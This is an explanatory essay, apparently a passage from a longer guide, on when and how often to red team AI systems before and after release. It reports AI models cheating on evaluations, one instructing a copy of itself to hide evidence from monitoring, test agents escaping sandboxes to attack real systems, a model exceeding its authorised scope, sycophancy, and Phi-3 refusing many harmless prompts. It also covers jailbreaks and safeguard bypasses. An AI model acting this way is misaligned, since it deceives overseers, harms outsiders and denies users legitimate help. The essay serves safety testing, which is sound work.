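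Even two weeks can leave testers little time with the right version. METR's published log of its work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model for programming, shows that METR received an early checkpoint on 4 November 2025 and another on 7 November. On 11 November OpenAI told METR to treat the second checkpoint as final. The next day OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected the results and said METR should ideally rerun its evaluations. METR sent OpenAI a draft report on 14 November.

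Most of the published results therefore come from tests after the warning, and METR had about two days for those tests before it shared the draft. It published the assessment on 19 November, according to METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*. Five days between a draft and publication might be enough to delay a launch or tighten a filter, but would hardly be enough to retrain a model and test it again.

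A short test can also underestimate what a model can do. METR said it had tested o3 and o4-mini with only simple agent scaffolds (the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task) and expected better performance with more effort. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* also quotes METR's view that capability testing before deployment "is not a sufficient risk management strategy by itself".

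Government testers have faced the same limit. In 2024 the US and UK institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and gave Anthropic their findings before the model's release on 22 October. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* calls the findings preliminary because time and resources were limited. Both institutes got past the safeguards they tested, the US team in most cases and the UK team routinely. NIST's summary doesn't mention any change Anthropic made in response, so it doesn't show that the testing altered the release.

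More testing time wouldn't solve every problem. METR (2026) had access to the final checkpoint of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, to the model's raw reasoning and to a "railfree" version, which was presumably less restricted. It tried to measure the model's time horizon, which is how long a human expert would take on tasks that the model completes half of the time. The model cheated so often that the estimate depended on how METR scored the cheating. It was about 11 hours if every cheating attempt counted as a failure and more than 270 hours if the successful ones counted as successes, and METR considered neither figure robust. Testing for longer with the same tasks wouldn't have fixed this.

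### What repeated access achieved

Outside testers have had more influence when they could return to a system as its developers changed it. Anthropic gave the US and UK teams several early versions of its classifiers and kept sharing newer ones. The teams tested the classifiers on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before deployment. They also received safeguard prototypes, models with protection ranging from none to full, internal documents and live classifier scores. During critical phases, they were in touch with Anthropic every day.

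This much help makes the tests less like an attack by a stranger, who wouldn't see the classifier's scores, but better at finding faults in a limited time. Anthropic believes prolonged work gave testers the expertise to find more complex weaknesses than they would have found in a single evaluation. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* likewise credits non-public tools and details of the safeguards.

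The restructured architecture is the strongest sign that this access changed an outcome. A weakness in one version of a filter led Anthropic to change the design of later versions, so the finding remained useful after the original version was gone. But Anthropic reports that testers found weaknesses both before and after deployment and doesn't say when they found this one, so the case is clearer evidence for repeated access than for testing before release. Anthropic also chose which successes to publish and doesn't say what the changes cost or how many attacks they stopped.

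OpenAI's work with the UK institute began while it was still developing GPT-5. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* reports that between May and August 2025 the two tested and improved safeguards against biological misuse in GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI supplied prototypes of its safeguards, models without guardrails, internal policy guidance and access to its monitoring models. The US centre, which had studied ChatGPT Agent's architecture before release, later found two vulnerabilities that OpenAI's engineers had at first thought useless to an attacker. Early access can therefore help testers find flaws in a later version.

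Retesting a model also matters because a newer checkpoint can be more capable. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) describes how the UK institute tested a newer checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview about a month after the model's launch. In three of ten attempts, the newer checkpoint completed a simulated attack on a computer network that no model had completed before. Both checkpoints had the same product name, so a reader who knew only the earlier result would have underestimated the newer one.

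### The UK institute and Claude Mythos 5.1

On 1 September 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 without letting the UK institute test it first. The Financial Times reported the decision. According to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time the institute had been absent from pre-release evaluations of an Anthropic model, and similar US organisations did get access. Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards than Anthropic's generally available model, and the company offers it only to approved partners.

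Anthropic's stated reason was that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. The company declined to comment further to the Financial Times, according to Minval Politika's Russian-language article *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*. The restriction alone doesn't explain the decision. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, points out that the UK institute was able to test the previous version, Mythos 5, even though Anthropic had also limited it to selected US organisations.

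A more likely explanation emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share their newest models with the institute until US authorities had tested them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* reports that the White House wanted time to secure US systems before partners received the models.

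A senior US official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. But the UK institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release at the start of September, so either the US review of Astra finished earlier or the policy was less consistent than the official suggested. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) links the request to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies launched on 22 September.

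The White House reversed the restriction in October, according to a Telegraph report cited in LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. LBC also attributes Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1 to the White House request, which goes further than Anthropic's explanation. The UK's AI minister then confirmed that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He didn't list them all, and The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* doesn't report whether Mythos 5.1 was among them.

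Any test of Mythos 5.1 by the UK institute would now come after the launch. Ticong notes that a later review can still uncover problems, but too late for the developer to change safeguards before anyone uses the model. The missed test mattered because the institute had recently seen Mythos 5 misbehave during cyber evaluations. Anthropic reported that, in its simulations, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5, and the institute was well placed to check that claim before release.

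The model may still have had good outside testing, since American organisations had access. METR also lists an assessment of Claude Opus 5.5, in partnership with Anthropic, on the day Opus 5.5 launched. But Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reports British fears that only the US government would review frontier models. If only one team tests a model, nobody can compare its findings with a second team's to estimate how many flaws both missed.

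### Harm before public release

Public release is a sensible deadline for finding flaws that only customers or outside attackers will trigger. A fraudster, for example, can't trick the refund agent until it answers real e-mail. But before customers see a powerful model, its developer may use it internally for weeks to write software, run experiments or analyse confidential data. During that time, the model could escape the developer's control or sabotage its work.

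When METR assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it was concerned that AI systems might speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, or might acquire resources and evade shutdown without human help. Both could happen before public deployment, so METR tried to forecast what OpenAI's models might be able to do over the next six months, including models OpenAI was using only internally.

METR projected the model's measured time horizon of about 2 hours and 42 minutes forward, using many plausible combinations of that measurement and the rate at which OpenAI's models had been improving. To allow for internal use, it assumed that OpenAI might have had an equally capable model 60 days before the release. For each future date, it took the value that only 2.5% of the projections exceeded, which gave an upper estimate of 13 hours and 25 minutes for April 2026. METR judged that even a 20-hour time horizon would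 be too short for the catastrophes it was considering, so it concluded that the risk from continued development was low.

With this method, a test of one model can inform decisions about the next before that model exists. But the method can't account for an unexpected breakthrough. It also depended on OpenAI's answers to questions about training and internal use, which METR did not independently verify. The forecast is also hard to check afterwards. METR's standard estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 was about 11 hours, below the upper estimate for April, but the result was far higher when successful cheating counted.

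METR's report on GPT-5 suggested that developers should ideally run such evaluations before or during training, with knowledge of their own training plans. An outside tester who receives a finished model can advise against releasing it, but by then the company may have been using it internally for some time.

Monitoring internal use can reveal behaviour that a separate test would miss. While monitoring GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI found incidents that it shared with METR, including attempts by the model to instruct another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed such behaviour and told outsiders, but said it might worry more if a later model misbehaved much less, because training could have taught that model to evade the monitoring. According to METR, checking for this would require deep access to the company's internal systems, which a traditional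 test before release doesn't provide.

### When the test itself causes harm

In 2026, several AI agents reached real systems during tests. In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents joined the attack. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. In September, Australian officials disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed files on a government health data portal in June. Mint reports that this happened during testing.

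The UK institute had its own incident in July, while testing whether Mythos 5 could retrieve protected information from a simulated network. After its first attempts failed, the model targeted a real open-source software project and submitted malicious code. The project's maintainer rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm. The institute ran the evaluation 122 times and recorded 19 unauthorised actions across ten of those runs; 17 of the actions involved Mythos 5.

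These figures don't show how the product behaves for ordinary users, because the institute had deliberately enabled internet access and switched off Anthropic's cyber safeguards, as Ticong reports. In a later analysis, Anthropic restarted the test from a particular point in the transcript, and Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of the runs. Three other models did so in 0% to 13%. The 83% applies only once a run has reached that point, so it's compatible with unauthorised actions in only 8% of the original runs. Kumari also reports, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, that the institute found the model often continued after being told that its target was a real person with no connection to the test.

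Testers sometimes need to remove a model's safeguards to find out what it can do, but the incidents show that this can put outsiders at risk. Someone therefore has to check that the test environment is isolated before a capable agent runs in it. For such an agent, the first deadline for testing comes when it can reach the internet, which may be long before staff or customers use it.

Accidents can also reduce later testing. Anthropic paused some external cyber evaluations and tightened its containment and monitoring after the Mythos 5 episode. The pause may have protected other organisations from further mistakes, but it also gave outside testers less opportunity to look for flaws.

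### Delaying or cancelling a release

Findings before release can lead to a delay even when nobody can fix the model quickly. The Russian news report *Anthropic отложила широкий доступ к Mythos на четыре месяца из-за рисков кибератак* (2026) cites Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that the company had planned to release Mythos in February 2026 but postponed broad access by four months to build safeguards against misuse. Selected organisations had access to Mythos Preview from April, so Anthropic could learn from limited use while it prepared a wider release. Amodei's account doesn't identify a test that caused the delay.

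OpenAI went further with GPT-6.1 Astra. In September 2026 it shelved the public release planned for October after internal tests showed that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. Reuters reported this, citing the Wall Street Journal, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). If the report is accurate, the tests were early enough to protect customers, but they came after OpenAI had paid for most of the model's development. Cancelling a public release also doesn't by itself end internal use.

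A developer could set the deadline earlier, at points during training. OpenAI has proposed safety cases as a condition for continuing training runs. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated purpose. To make one during training, the developer would have to test a snapshot of the model, forecast what further training might add, and show that its monitoring and isolation would be adequate for the resulting model.

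Such a rule could prevent a company from creating a model that it can't safely keep, even on its own computers. But the company would have to decide when the evidence is weakest, since a snapshot can look either safer or more dangerous than the finished model. Each pause would also delay the run and leave expensive computers idle or in need of other work. The rule makes most sense when L in the formula is very large and the harm could begin before release.

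The refund agent needs no safety case during training, because a snapshot with no tools can't pay anyone. The first serious deadline for a safety case comes when an engineer replaces the dummy payment system with a real one, even if only the retailer's own staff can e-mail the agent.

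## Why test again after release?

A release candidate can pass every test and still become unsafe later. Some safeguards only work fully in the live service, the system keeps changing after launch, and attackers get better at breaking it. Testing after release can catch these problems, although users sometimes find them first.

### Two flaws in ChatGPT Agent

OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent in July 2025. The agent can work on websites where its user has logged in, so anyone who takes control of it may be able to act as that user. CAISI, the US government centre that had early access to the product, red teamed the released version.

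According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI found two new security vulnerabilities in an OpenAI agent. Under certain circumstances, a sophisticated attacker could have remotely controlled the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonated the user on other websites. CAISI first thought other security measures made the flaws useless to an attacker, but then found it could bypass those measures by combining the flaws with an attack on the AI itself. The combination worked about half the time. CAISI reported the problem immediately, and OpenAI fixed it within one business day.

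CyberScoop reports that OpenAI's engineers had the early doubts, but OpenAI says CAISI had them. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) confirms the work but refers readers to OpenAI's post for the details, so the success rate and repair time come from OpenAI.

The Japan AI Safety Institute warns that a flaw that does no direct harm can still enable another attack, and the two flaws in ChatGPT Agent are an example. A security engineer might have dismissed them as unusable, and a specialist in language models might never have looked for them. OpenAI credits the discovery to a team that had both kinds of expertise.

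OpenAI had also tested the agent before launch. VentureBeat reports that 16 researchers with PhDs relevant to biosafety submitted 110 attack attempts, of which 16 exceeded the company's internal risk thresholds, and that OpenAI wrote fixes before the release. These testers had different expertise from CAISI's, so the comparison doesn't show that they overlooked anything. CAISI might have found the same flaws in a complete release candidate. The case is good evidence that serious flaws can survive until release, but weaker evidence that only a live test could have found them.

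PYMNTS's *OpenAI Fixes Flaw That Left Gmail Data Vulnerable*, citing Bloomberg, reports that outside researchers at the security firm Radware also found a flaw in Deep Research, a ChatGPT agent that OpenAI had introduced in February 2025. The flaw put users' e-mail data at risk, and OpenAI fixed it.

### Account bans and alarms

Testing the live system matters more for safeguards that respond to an attacker over time, such as monitoring and account bans, because earlier versions may lack them.

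When the UK's AI Security Institute worked with OpenAI on safeguards against biological misuse in 2025, the two teams met about once a week. The institute produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, which led OpenAI to change the product, correct how it enforced its policies, and train its classifiers further. End-to-end testing was especially useful because it revealed configurations of the product in which malicious content could get in or out without triggering moderation. A test of the model alone would probably have missed this fault.

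OpenAI switched off its account bans for these testers so that they could work efficiently. Towards the end of the most intensive period, the testers needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal attack that evaded all the moderation, and they set off many moderation flags while searching for it. OpenAI concludes that its monitoring would probably detect a real attacker and that a ban would eventually follow.

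It is reasonable to infer that account bans would stop an attack that triggers many flags, but a test with the bans switched off can't confirm it. Suppose an attacker needs 300 flagged messages to develop an attack, and the company closes an account after ten. The attacker then needs 30 accounts. If a new account takes a minute to open and costs nothing, the bans are only a nuisance. If each account requires a different verified payment card, they may stop the attack. Testers need to attack with the bans switched on to see whether accounts close after ten flags and how easily a banned person can return.

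The retailer's fraud department is a similar safeguard for the refund agent. Alerts from the staging environment may reach nobody. On the live service, the red team could arrange 20 false refunds to its own test accounts on a Saturday night and time how long someone takes to stop the agent. If nobody looks at the alerts until Monday morning, the retailer has found a serious flaw without changing or attacking the model.

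### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A live product also changes, and each change can invalidate earlier test results. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness during its first year in ChatGPT, each with new post-training. In April 2025, one update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users even when that was bad for them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

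OpenAI usually tests many small adjustments separately, combines the promising ones and evaluates the result. This update combined changes intended to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

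Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, describe how the company chose among many candidate versions of ChatGPT. It kept the few that scored highest on intelligence and safety, then ran A/B tests on some of its users, giving different groups different versions and comparing the results. A version that staff called HH won.

| Check before release | What it found | What it missed |
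|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations (stored sets of test questions) | Generally good results, including on behaviour | No evaluation used to approve releases measured sycophancy |
| A/B tests on a small share of users | Users preferred HH and were more likely to return daily | The measures did not show in enough detail how the model behaved |
| Hands-on testing by in-house experts | Some said the model "felt" slightly off | Nobody formally flagged sycophancy, and some testers worried more about tone and style |
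| Safety evaluations that could block a release | HH was among the highest-scoring candidates | They focused mostly on harm by malicious users |

OpenAI's A/B tests take users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings into account, and OpenAI had also trained the model partly on such ratings. A model that pleases users by flattering them would tend to do well in both the tests and training. The tests could therefore confirm that users liked the model, but they were a poor check on whether training had made it too flattering.

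OpenAI later said it had been wrong to trust good metrics over the unease of a few experienced testers. An ordinary red team might not have changed the outcome, because it looks for attacks, and a lonely person who enjoys flattery isn't attacking the model. OpenAI's procedure also reserved red teaming for frontier models and risky new kinds of product, and the company expected this update to be fairly subtle.

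The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained. By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new problems. The update was in use, at least in part, for about five days.

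But the replacement had the same fault to some degree. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI went back to a version from late March called GG, and that Sam Altman, its chief executive, had described "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, as too sycophantic. OpenAI didn't want to go back further and lose GG's gains in maths, science and coding. An earlier version may also be unsafe, so a developer who plans to return to one should run the new test on it too. OpenAI had no sycophancy test ready, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

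OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the metrics look good. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the episode, had already blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. A trial of a few days could easily miss such changes in use.

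### Old instructions in Grok

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, failed in July 2025 although its underlying model had not changed, by xAI's account. On 8 July, it spent hours posting praise for Hitler and antisemitic remarks on X. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces xAI's explanation, which traced the failure to an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time the night before. The update accidentally restored old instructions to speak bluntly, reflect the tone of users' posts and keep replies engaging, which led the bot to answer extremist posts with extremist replies. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot.

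To find the cause, xAI ran experiments that included removing parts of the instructions to see which ones mattered. These experiments were much like the persistence test of the refund agent, except that xAI's failure was already public.

xAI's head of legal affairs later told members of Congress that the update had not altered the model's parameters, training data or fine-tuning. As Jewish Insider reports, she placed the fault in the software that connects the bot to X. If that is right, a test of the model by itself would have found nothing wrong, however recent it was.

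NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) points instead to a weekend update that instructed Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, and reports that xAI removed the line on the Tuesday. The two accounts differ on which instructions were responsible and whether someone introduced them deliberately, but both attribute the failure to a change of instructions. Either way, xAI needed to test the assembled bot again after the change.

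xAI had already had a warning. In May, according to The Decoder, an employee acting alone added a passage about "white genocide" in South Africa to Grok's system prompt, and Grok repeated such claims in public. Office of Senator Hickenlooper's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025) records that xAI also blamed an "unauthorized modification" when Grok engaged in Holocaust denial that month, and promised that nobody would be able to change the prompts without review. The letter asks what checks the company introduced. A rule about editing prompts might not have prevented the July failure in any case, because on xAI's account the old instructions returned through a change to other code. A test that sent the complete bot a set of hostile posts after every update would have had a better chance of catching it.

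This failure then led to another. Grok 4, which xAI had released that week, had no answer when users asked for its surname, so it searched the web. The search turned up a viral meme about the earlier episode, in which Grok had called itself "MechaHitler" (Willison, 2025). xAI changed the prompt again. No test in early July could have included this meme, because it didn't exist yet. A system that reads the web can therefore start to fail even when its developer has changed nothing.

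The repairs also changed Grok. The Decoder reports that Grok got new instructions on 11 July and that xAI restored an earlier prompt on 15 July, which again allowed politically incorrect answers. Test results from the start of the month were therefore for a bot that had since changed several times, while keeping much the same name.

### How further training weakens safeguards

Microsoft (2026) warns that fine-tuning a model after deployment can readily undo its safety training, and that teams keep adapting models this way. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples, usually to make the model better at one job. It changes the same internal numbers, called weights, that the model's refusals depend on. If the new examples never call for a refusal, the model's refusals may weaken as a side effect.

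Suppose the retailer has 100 stored test e-mails that ask for another customer's address, and the released model refuses 98 of them. A year later, the retailer fine-tunes the model on 5,000 recent replies that customers rated highly. Customers seldom rate refusals highly, so hardly any of the replies contain one. The new model is quicker and friendlier, but it refuses only 80 of the 100 e-mails. The drop is far too large to be chance, and nobody attacked the model or changed its filters.

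The retailer made much the same mistake as OpenAI did with GPT-4o by letting customers' approval decide what the model should learn. Both companies wanted a better product and did not mean to remove a safeguard, so they would have no particular reason to suspect a problem unless they routinely reran the old tests.

Regression tests of the kind that Ahmad and colleagues describe would reveal the drop from 98 to 80, but would miss a new weakness that nobody had written a question about, such as a tendency to reveal customers' telephone numbers. The retailer would have to let people try new attacks on the new version to find that kind of weakness.

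With two companies involved, it is easy for neither to take responsibility for this testing. The supplier tested the original model before release but may never see the retailer's fine-tuned version. The supplier's results are therefore for a different model from the one that customers use, though the retailer may assume that it bought a safe model.

### Better attackers

Even a system that never changed would become easier to attack as people shared what they had learned and got better tools. Government red teamers working with Anthropic built automated systems that improve an attack in repeated steps, and used one to turn a weaker universal jailbreak into an effective one. CAISI used ChatGPT Agent to help look for flaws in ChatGPT Agent itself, and criminals can use such tools as well.

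A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose experts need an average of 2,000 hours to find a universal jailbreak for a certain filter, and attackers around the world spend 200 hours a week on it. If they succeed at a steady average rate, the chance that they find one in a given week is:

1 − e^(−200/2,000) ≈ 10%

If better tools reduce the average to 500 hours, the chance becomes:

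1 − e^(−200/500) ≈ 33%

The filter is the same, and the original estimate was correct when the testers made it. It simply describes the attackers of that time.

Developers also improve their safeguards. Md Raz, a doctoral student at New York University who studies cybersecurity and AI, told CyberScoop that in his experience each new commercial model is harder to jailbreak than the last. He thought coding models were less sensitive to the purpose of a request and that open-source models' guardrails were easier to bypass. This is one researcher's impression, but the UK institute also judged that OpenAI's safeguards became substantially stronger over the months of testing.

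New models may be harder to break than their predecessors even as attackers get better at breaking any given model. If so, a system that stays in service for years without new safeguards is most at risk. A retailer that tested its agent thoroughly in 2026 and has not changed or retested it since should not assume that the result still holds in 2028.

An attacker's abilities also depend on access and on the team's mix of skills. OpenAI says inside information helped the UK institute find failures that would be much harder for malicious users to find. A company still has reason to fix such flaws, because the information could leak, and better AI tools might later let one patient, less skilled person find an exploit that takes a government team this year.

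### Harm before anyone finds the flaw

Testing after release comes too late for the people a flaw has already harmed. When OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update, about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital, and three died. The April update was in use for only a few days, so it can't have caused all these cases, and a newspaper investigation can't establish how many of the crises would have happened anyway. But the cases show how serious the harm can be while a company is still learning about a problem.

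A company can miss failures in a live service if it isn't looking for them. OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. One of its first warnings came in March, when people sent Altman and other executives strange e-mails about conversations in which ChatGPT had seemed to understand them as nobody else had.

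Some harms are so rare that a developer may need data from the live service even to compare two versions of a model. After the release of GPT-5 in August, OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, equivalent to 560,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users. In a trial with 10,000 people, the same rate would mean about seven cases. If seven people showed such signs with one version and ten did with another, the developer could not tell whether the second version was worse or the difference was due to chance.

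A flaw does more harm the longer it lasts and the more often it causes trouble. Grok's faulty instructions were live for 16 hours, and the GPT-4o update was in use for about five days. OpenAI fixed ChatGPT Agent within one business day of CAISI reporting its flaws, but users could have been at risk before the report. A developer that relies on testing after release should therefore try to find flaws sooner as well as fix them faster.

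Tests after release are still worthwhile, since the flaws would exist without them, but developers have reason not to postpone a test they could run earlier. Before exposing users to their changes, xAI could have sent hostile posts to a private copy of the bot, and OpenAI could have tested GPT-4o for sycophancy.

### Live service or staging environment?

The Japan AI Safety Institute allows testers to use a staging or development environment because tests can disrupt a live service. But it wants them to judge risks from the system's actual configuration and real environment, because standard evaluation tools cannot confirm that a system's protections are adequate.

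The retailer can deal with this conflict by dividing the work among its environments.

| Environment | Suitable tests for the refund agent | What they can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Early attempts at a new attack, with the payment tool disconnected | Whether other parts of the system would stop the attack |
| Staging | Attacks on the complete software, including ones that might corrupt records or overload it | How staff respond, and whether the live settings are the same |
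| Live service | A few known attacks, with test accounts and small sums | The effect of anything too dangerous to try near real customers |

The team can look for attacks in staging, where mistakes do little harm, then repeat the successful ones on the live service to check whether alarms and bans stop them. If an attack works in staging but fails on the live service, the team should find out why. A real safeguard may have stopped it, or the cause may be an accidental difference between the two systems that will disappear with the next update. An attack that fails in staging could still work on the live service, so the team should try a few of the failed attacks there too.

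Testing in a staging environment works only if it closely matches the live one. Otherwise the team might attack last month's system prompt, or an order database without the plug-in that was added to the live agent last week. Comparing their settings before each test takes little time and may prevent a misleading result.

In its work with the UK institute, OpenAI built special configurations with selected safeguards switched off, so that testers could examine one part of the system at a time. This is a good way to find out what each safeguard contributes. The testers still need to attack the complete product afterwards, because the parts may fail together in ways that separate tests don't reveal.

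Using an artificial environment doesn't guarantee that a test is harmless, as incidents during cyber evaluations in 2026 showed. After models from OpenAI and another developer went beyond the scope of one of these evaluations at the UK institute, OpenAI called for conditions for stopping tests and clearer procedures for reporting incidents. Testing a powerful agent outside the live service protects customers only if the agent can't leave the test environment.

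### Weights that nobody can recall

Most of the benefits of testing after release depend on the developer's control over the system. OpenAI could restore an earlier GPT-4o for everyone because ChatGPT runs on computers OpenAI controls. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up that control. Anyone can copy the file, run it without filters or monitoring and ignore later corrections, and the developer can't ban them.

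Microsoft warns that fine-tuning can undo a model's safety training. If so, people who have the weights can deliberately remove its refusals. A developer who wants to know how a published model could be misused should therefore test it before release with the refusals already removed, and should not rely on safeguards that only a hosted service can enforce.

Companies that have built products on a model with published weights can respond to later test results by adding their own filters or switching to another model. The results can also help the developer decide whether to publish its next model. But the developer can't recall weights it has already published, so a flaw that would be tolerable in a hosted service, where the developer can fix it in a day, may be a good reason to keep the weights private.

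### Limited release and bug bounties

A limited release reduces the harm that an undiscovered flaw can do, but it also produces less information. Suppose the retailer gets 10,000 customer e-mails a day and the agent wrongly pays out on one in 50,000. The agent would make a false payment about every five days if it served all customers, but only about every 250 days if it served 2% of them and handled 200 e-mails a day. A month without a loss would therefore be reassuring about common failures but provide almost no evidence about this one. The retailer can find such flaws sooner by having its red team attack the limited version instead of waiting for a real fraudster.

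Which users test an update matters, as well as how many. OpenAI tried HH on a small group before the general release, and the trial made the company more confident in a bad update. It has since planned an opt-in "alpha" phase for some updates, in which users give it direct feedback. Their comments may reveal faults that don't show up in thumbs-up ratings. But volunteers who enjoy trying new software may be less vulnerable than the people a sycophantic chatbot harms most, and they know the update is unfinished.

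A developer can limit a model with dangerous abilities to organisations it trusts, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos 5.1. This makes misuse less likely, but trusted customers have little reason to attack the model, so the developer learns little from them about what criminals would do with it. The developer still needs red teamers before it opens access further.

Bug bounties give people a reason to attack a system by paying them for the flaws they find. Anthropic considers public bounties and expert teams complementary because bounties attract many reports from a wide range of people, while specialists are better at finding complex flaws that take deep technical knowledge. In tests of one version of its classifiers, only experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks, which supports this view.

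A bounty can also make reporting a flaw more attractive than exploiting it. If the refund limit is €20, a fraudster needs more than 50 false refunds to earn more than a €1,000 bounty, and risks detection each time, so reporting the flaw is the easier way to make money. If the limit is €5,000, a single false refund is worth five times the bounty. The retailer would then have to offer a much larger bounty or, more cheaply, lower the limit.

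Like any test of a released product, a bounty on the live service starts when customers are already exposed. The retailer could reduce this risk by opening the programme on a staging copy before launch, then moving it to the live service. Outsiders could then look for the obvious flaws while the system used only fake money.

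## How often should tests be repeated before and after release?

A developer can repeat its tests on fixed dates, after certain events, or continuously with automated tools. Findings go out of date as systems change and attackers learn, so a test before launch doesn't protect a live service for long. How soon to test again depends on how often new flaws appear, how likely a test is to find them, and how much harm they do before they are found.

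### Calendar, trigger and continuous schedules

A calendar schedule, such as an expert test every quarter, is easy to budget for and easy for an outsider to check. It also covers changes nobody in the company noticed, such as a new trick spreading among fraudsters. But the test dates don't depend on when the system changes. If the retailer gives its refund agent a new tool the day after a quarterly test, customers could be using an untested version for nearly three months.

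A retest trigger is an event, such as a new tool or further training, after which a system should be red teamed again. Triggers let the retailer test a change before customers see it, but only if someone recognises the event. A rule to retest after every deliberate prompt change might not have covered the accidental change that affected Grok. A company that rents its model may not hear about every change its supplier makes.

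In continuous testing, software attacks the system every day or every hour, often with the help of other AI models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes this kind of testing for the systems in which the company trains its models. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models repeatedly try to reach the internet, get past the security barriers or contact agents that should be out of reach. This testing suits automation because a program can check whether a message reached the internet much more easily than whether a reply to a grieving customer was manipulative.

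### Rounds of attack and repair

Before release, testers usually repeat their attacks each time engineers repair the system. Microsoft described an early example in *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024). It trained Phi-3, a family of small language models, for safety in what it called a "break-fix" cycle.

Each round had five stages. Engineers assembled a set of safety examples, then trained the model on them together with ordinary examples of good answers. They ran automated tests on the resulting versions and picked release candidates. An independent red team attacked the candidates. Finally, the engineers used the red team's findings and the test scores to decide what to cover in the next round of training.

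The red team imitated two kinds of user, one who simply asks for harmful content and one who tries to bypass the safeguards with basic, widely known methods. It used software to generate and score many of the attacks, and corrected the scores by hand where necessary. It also ran the same tests on rival models so Microsoft could see whether a weakness was unique to Phi-3.

After several rounds, the models produced on average 75% less harmful content in response to prompts that the red team had used. Microsoft concluded that repeated rounds dealt with many more risks than a single round of training typically can. The measurement doesn't fully support that conclusion, because it compares the models before and after the whole process and can't separate the benefit of repetition from the benefit of more safety training.

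The models also refused many harmless requests. On a public test with 200 unsafe and 250 safe prompts, Phi-3-small refused 96.5% of the unsafe prompts and 26.4% of the safe ones. Meta's Llama 3 refused fewer of the unsafe prompts (81.5%) but only 2.4% of the safe ones. Each round of testing should therefore count both successful attacks and refusals of harmless requests.

Developers of models much stronger than Phi-3 have since moved some of the rounds into training itself. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused part of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident while it strengthened and red teamed its research systems. It then reviewed the paused work item by item and restarted what could safely resume. By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal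 use, and another before public release. Anthropic's work with government testers led it to restructure its classifiers, which is evidence that repeated rounds can produce deeper repairs than a patch. None of these accounts compares one round with several, so the best number of rounds remains a matter of judgement.

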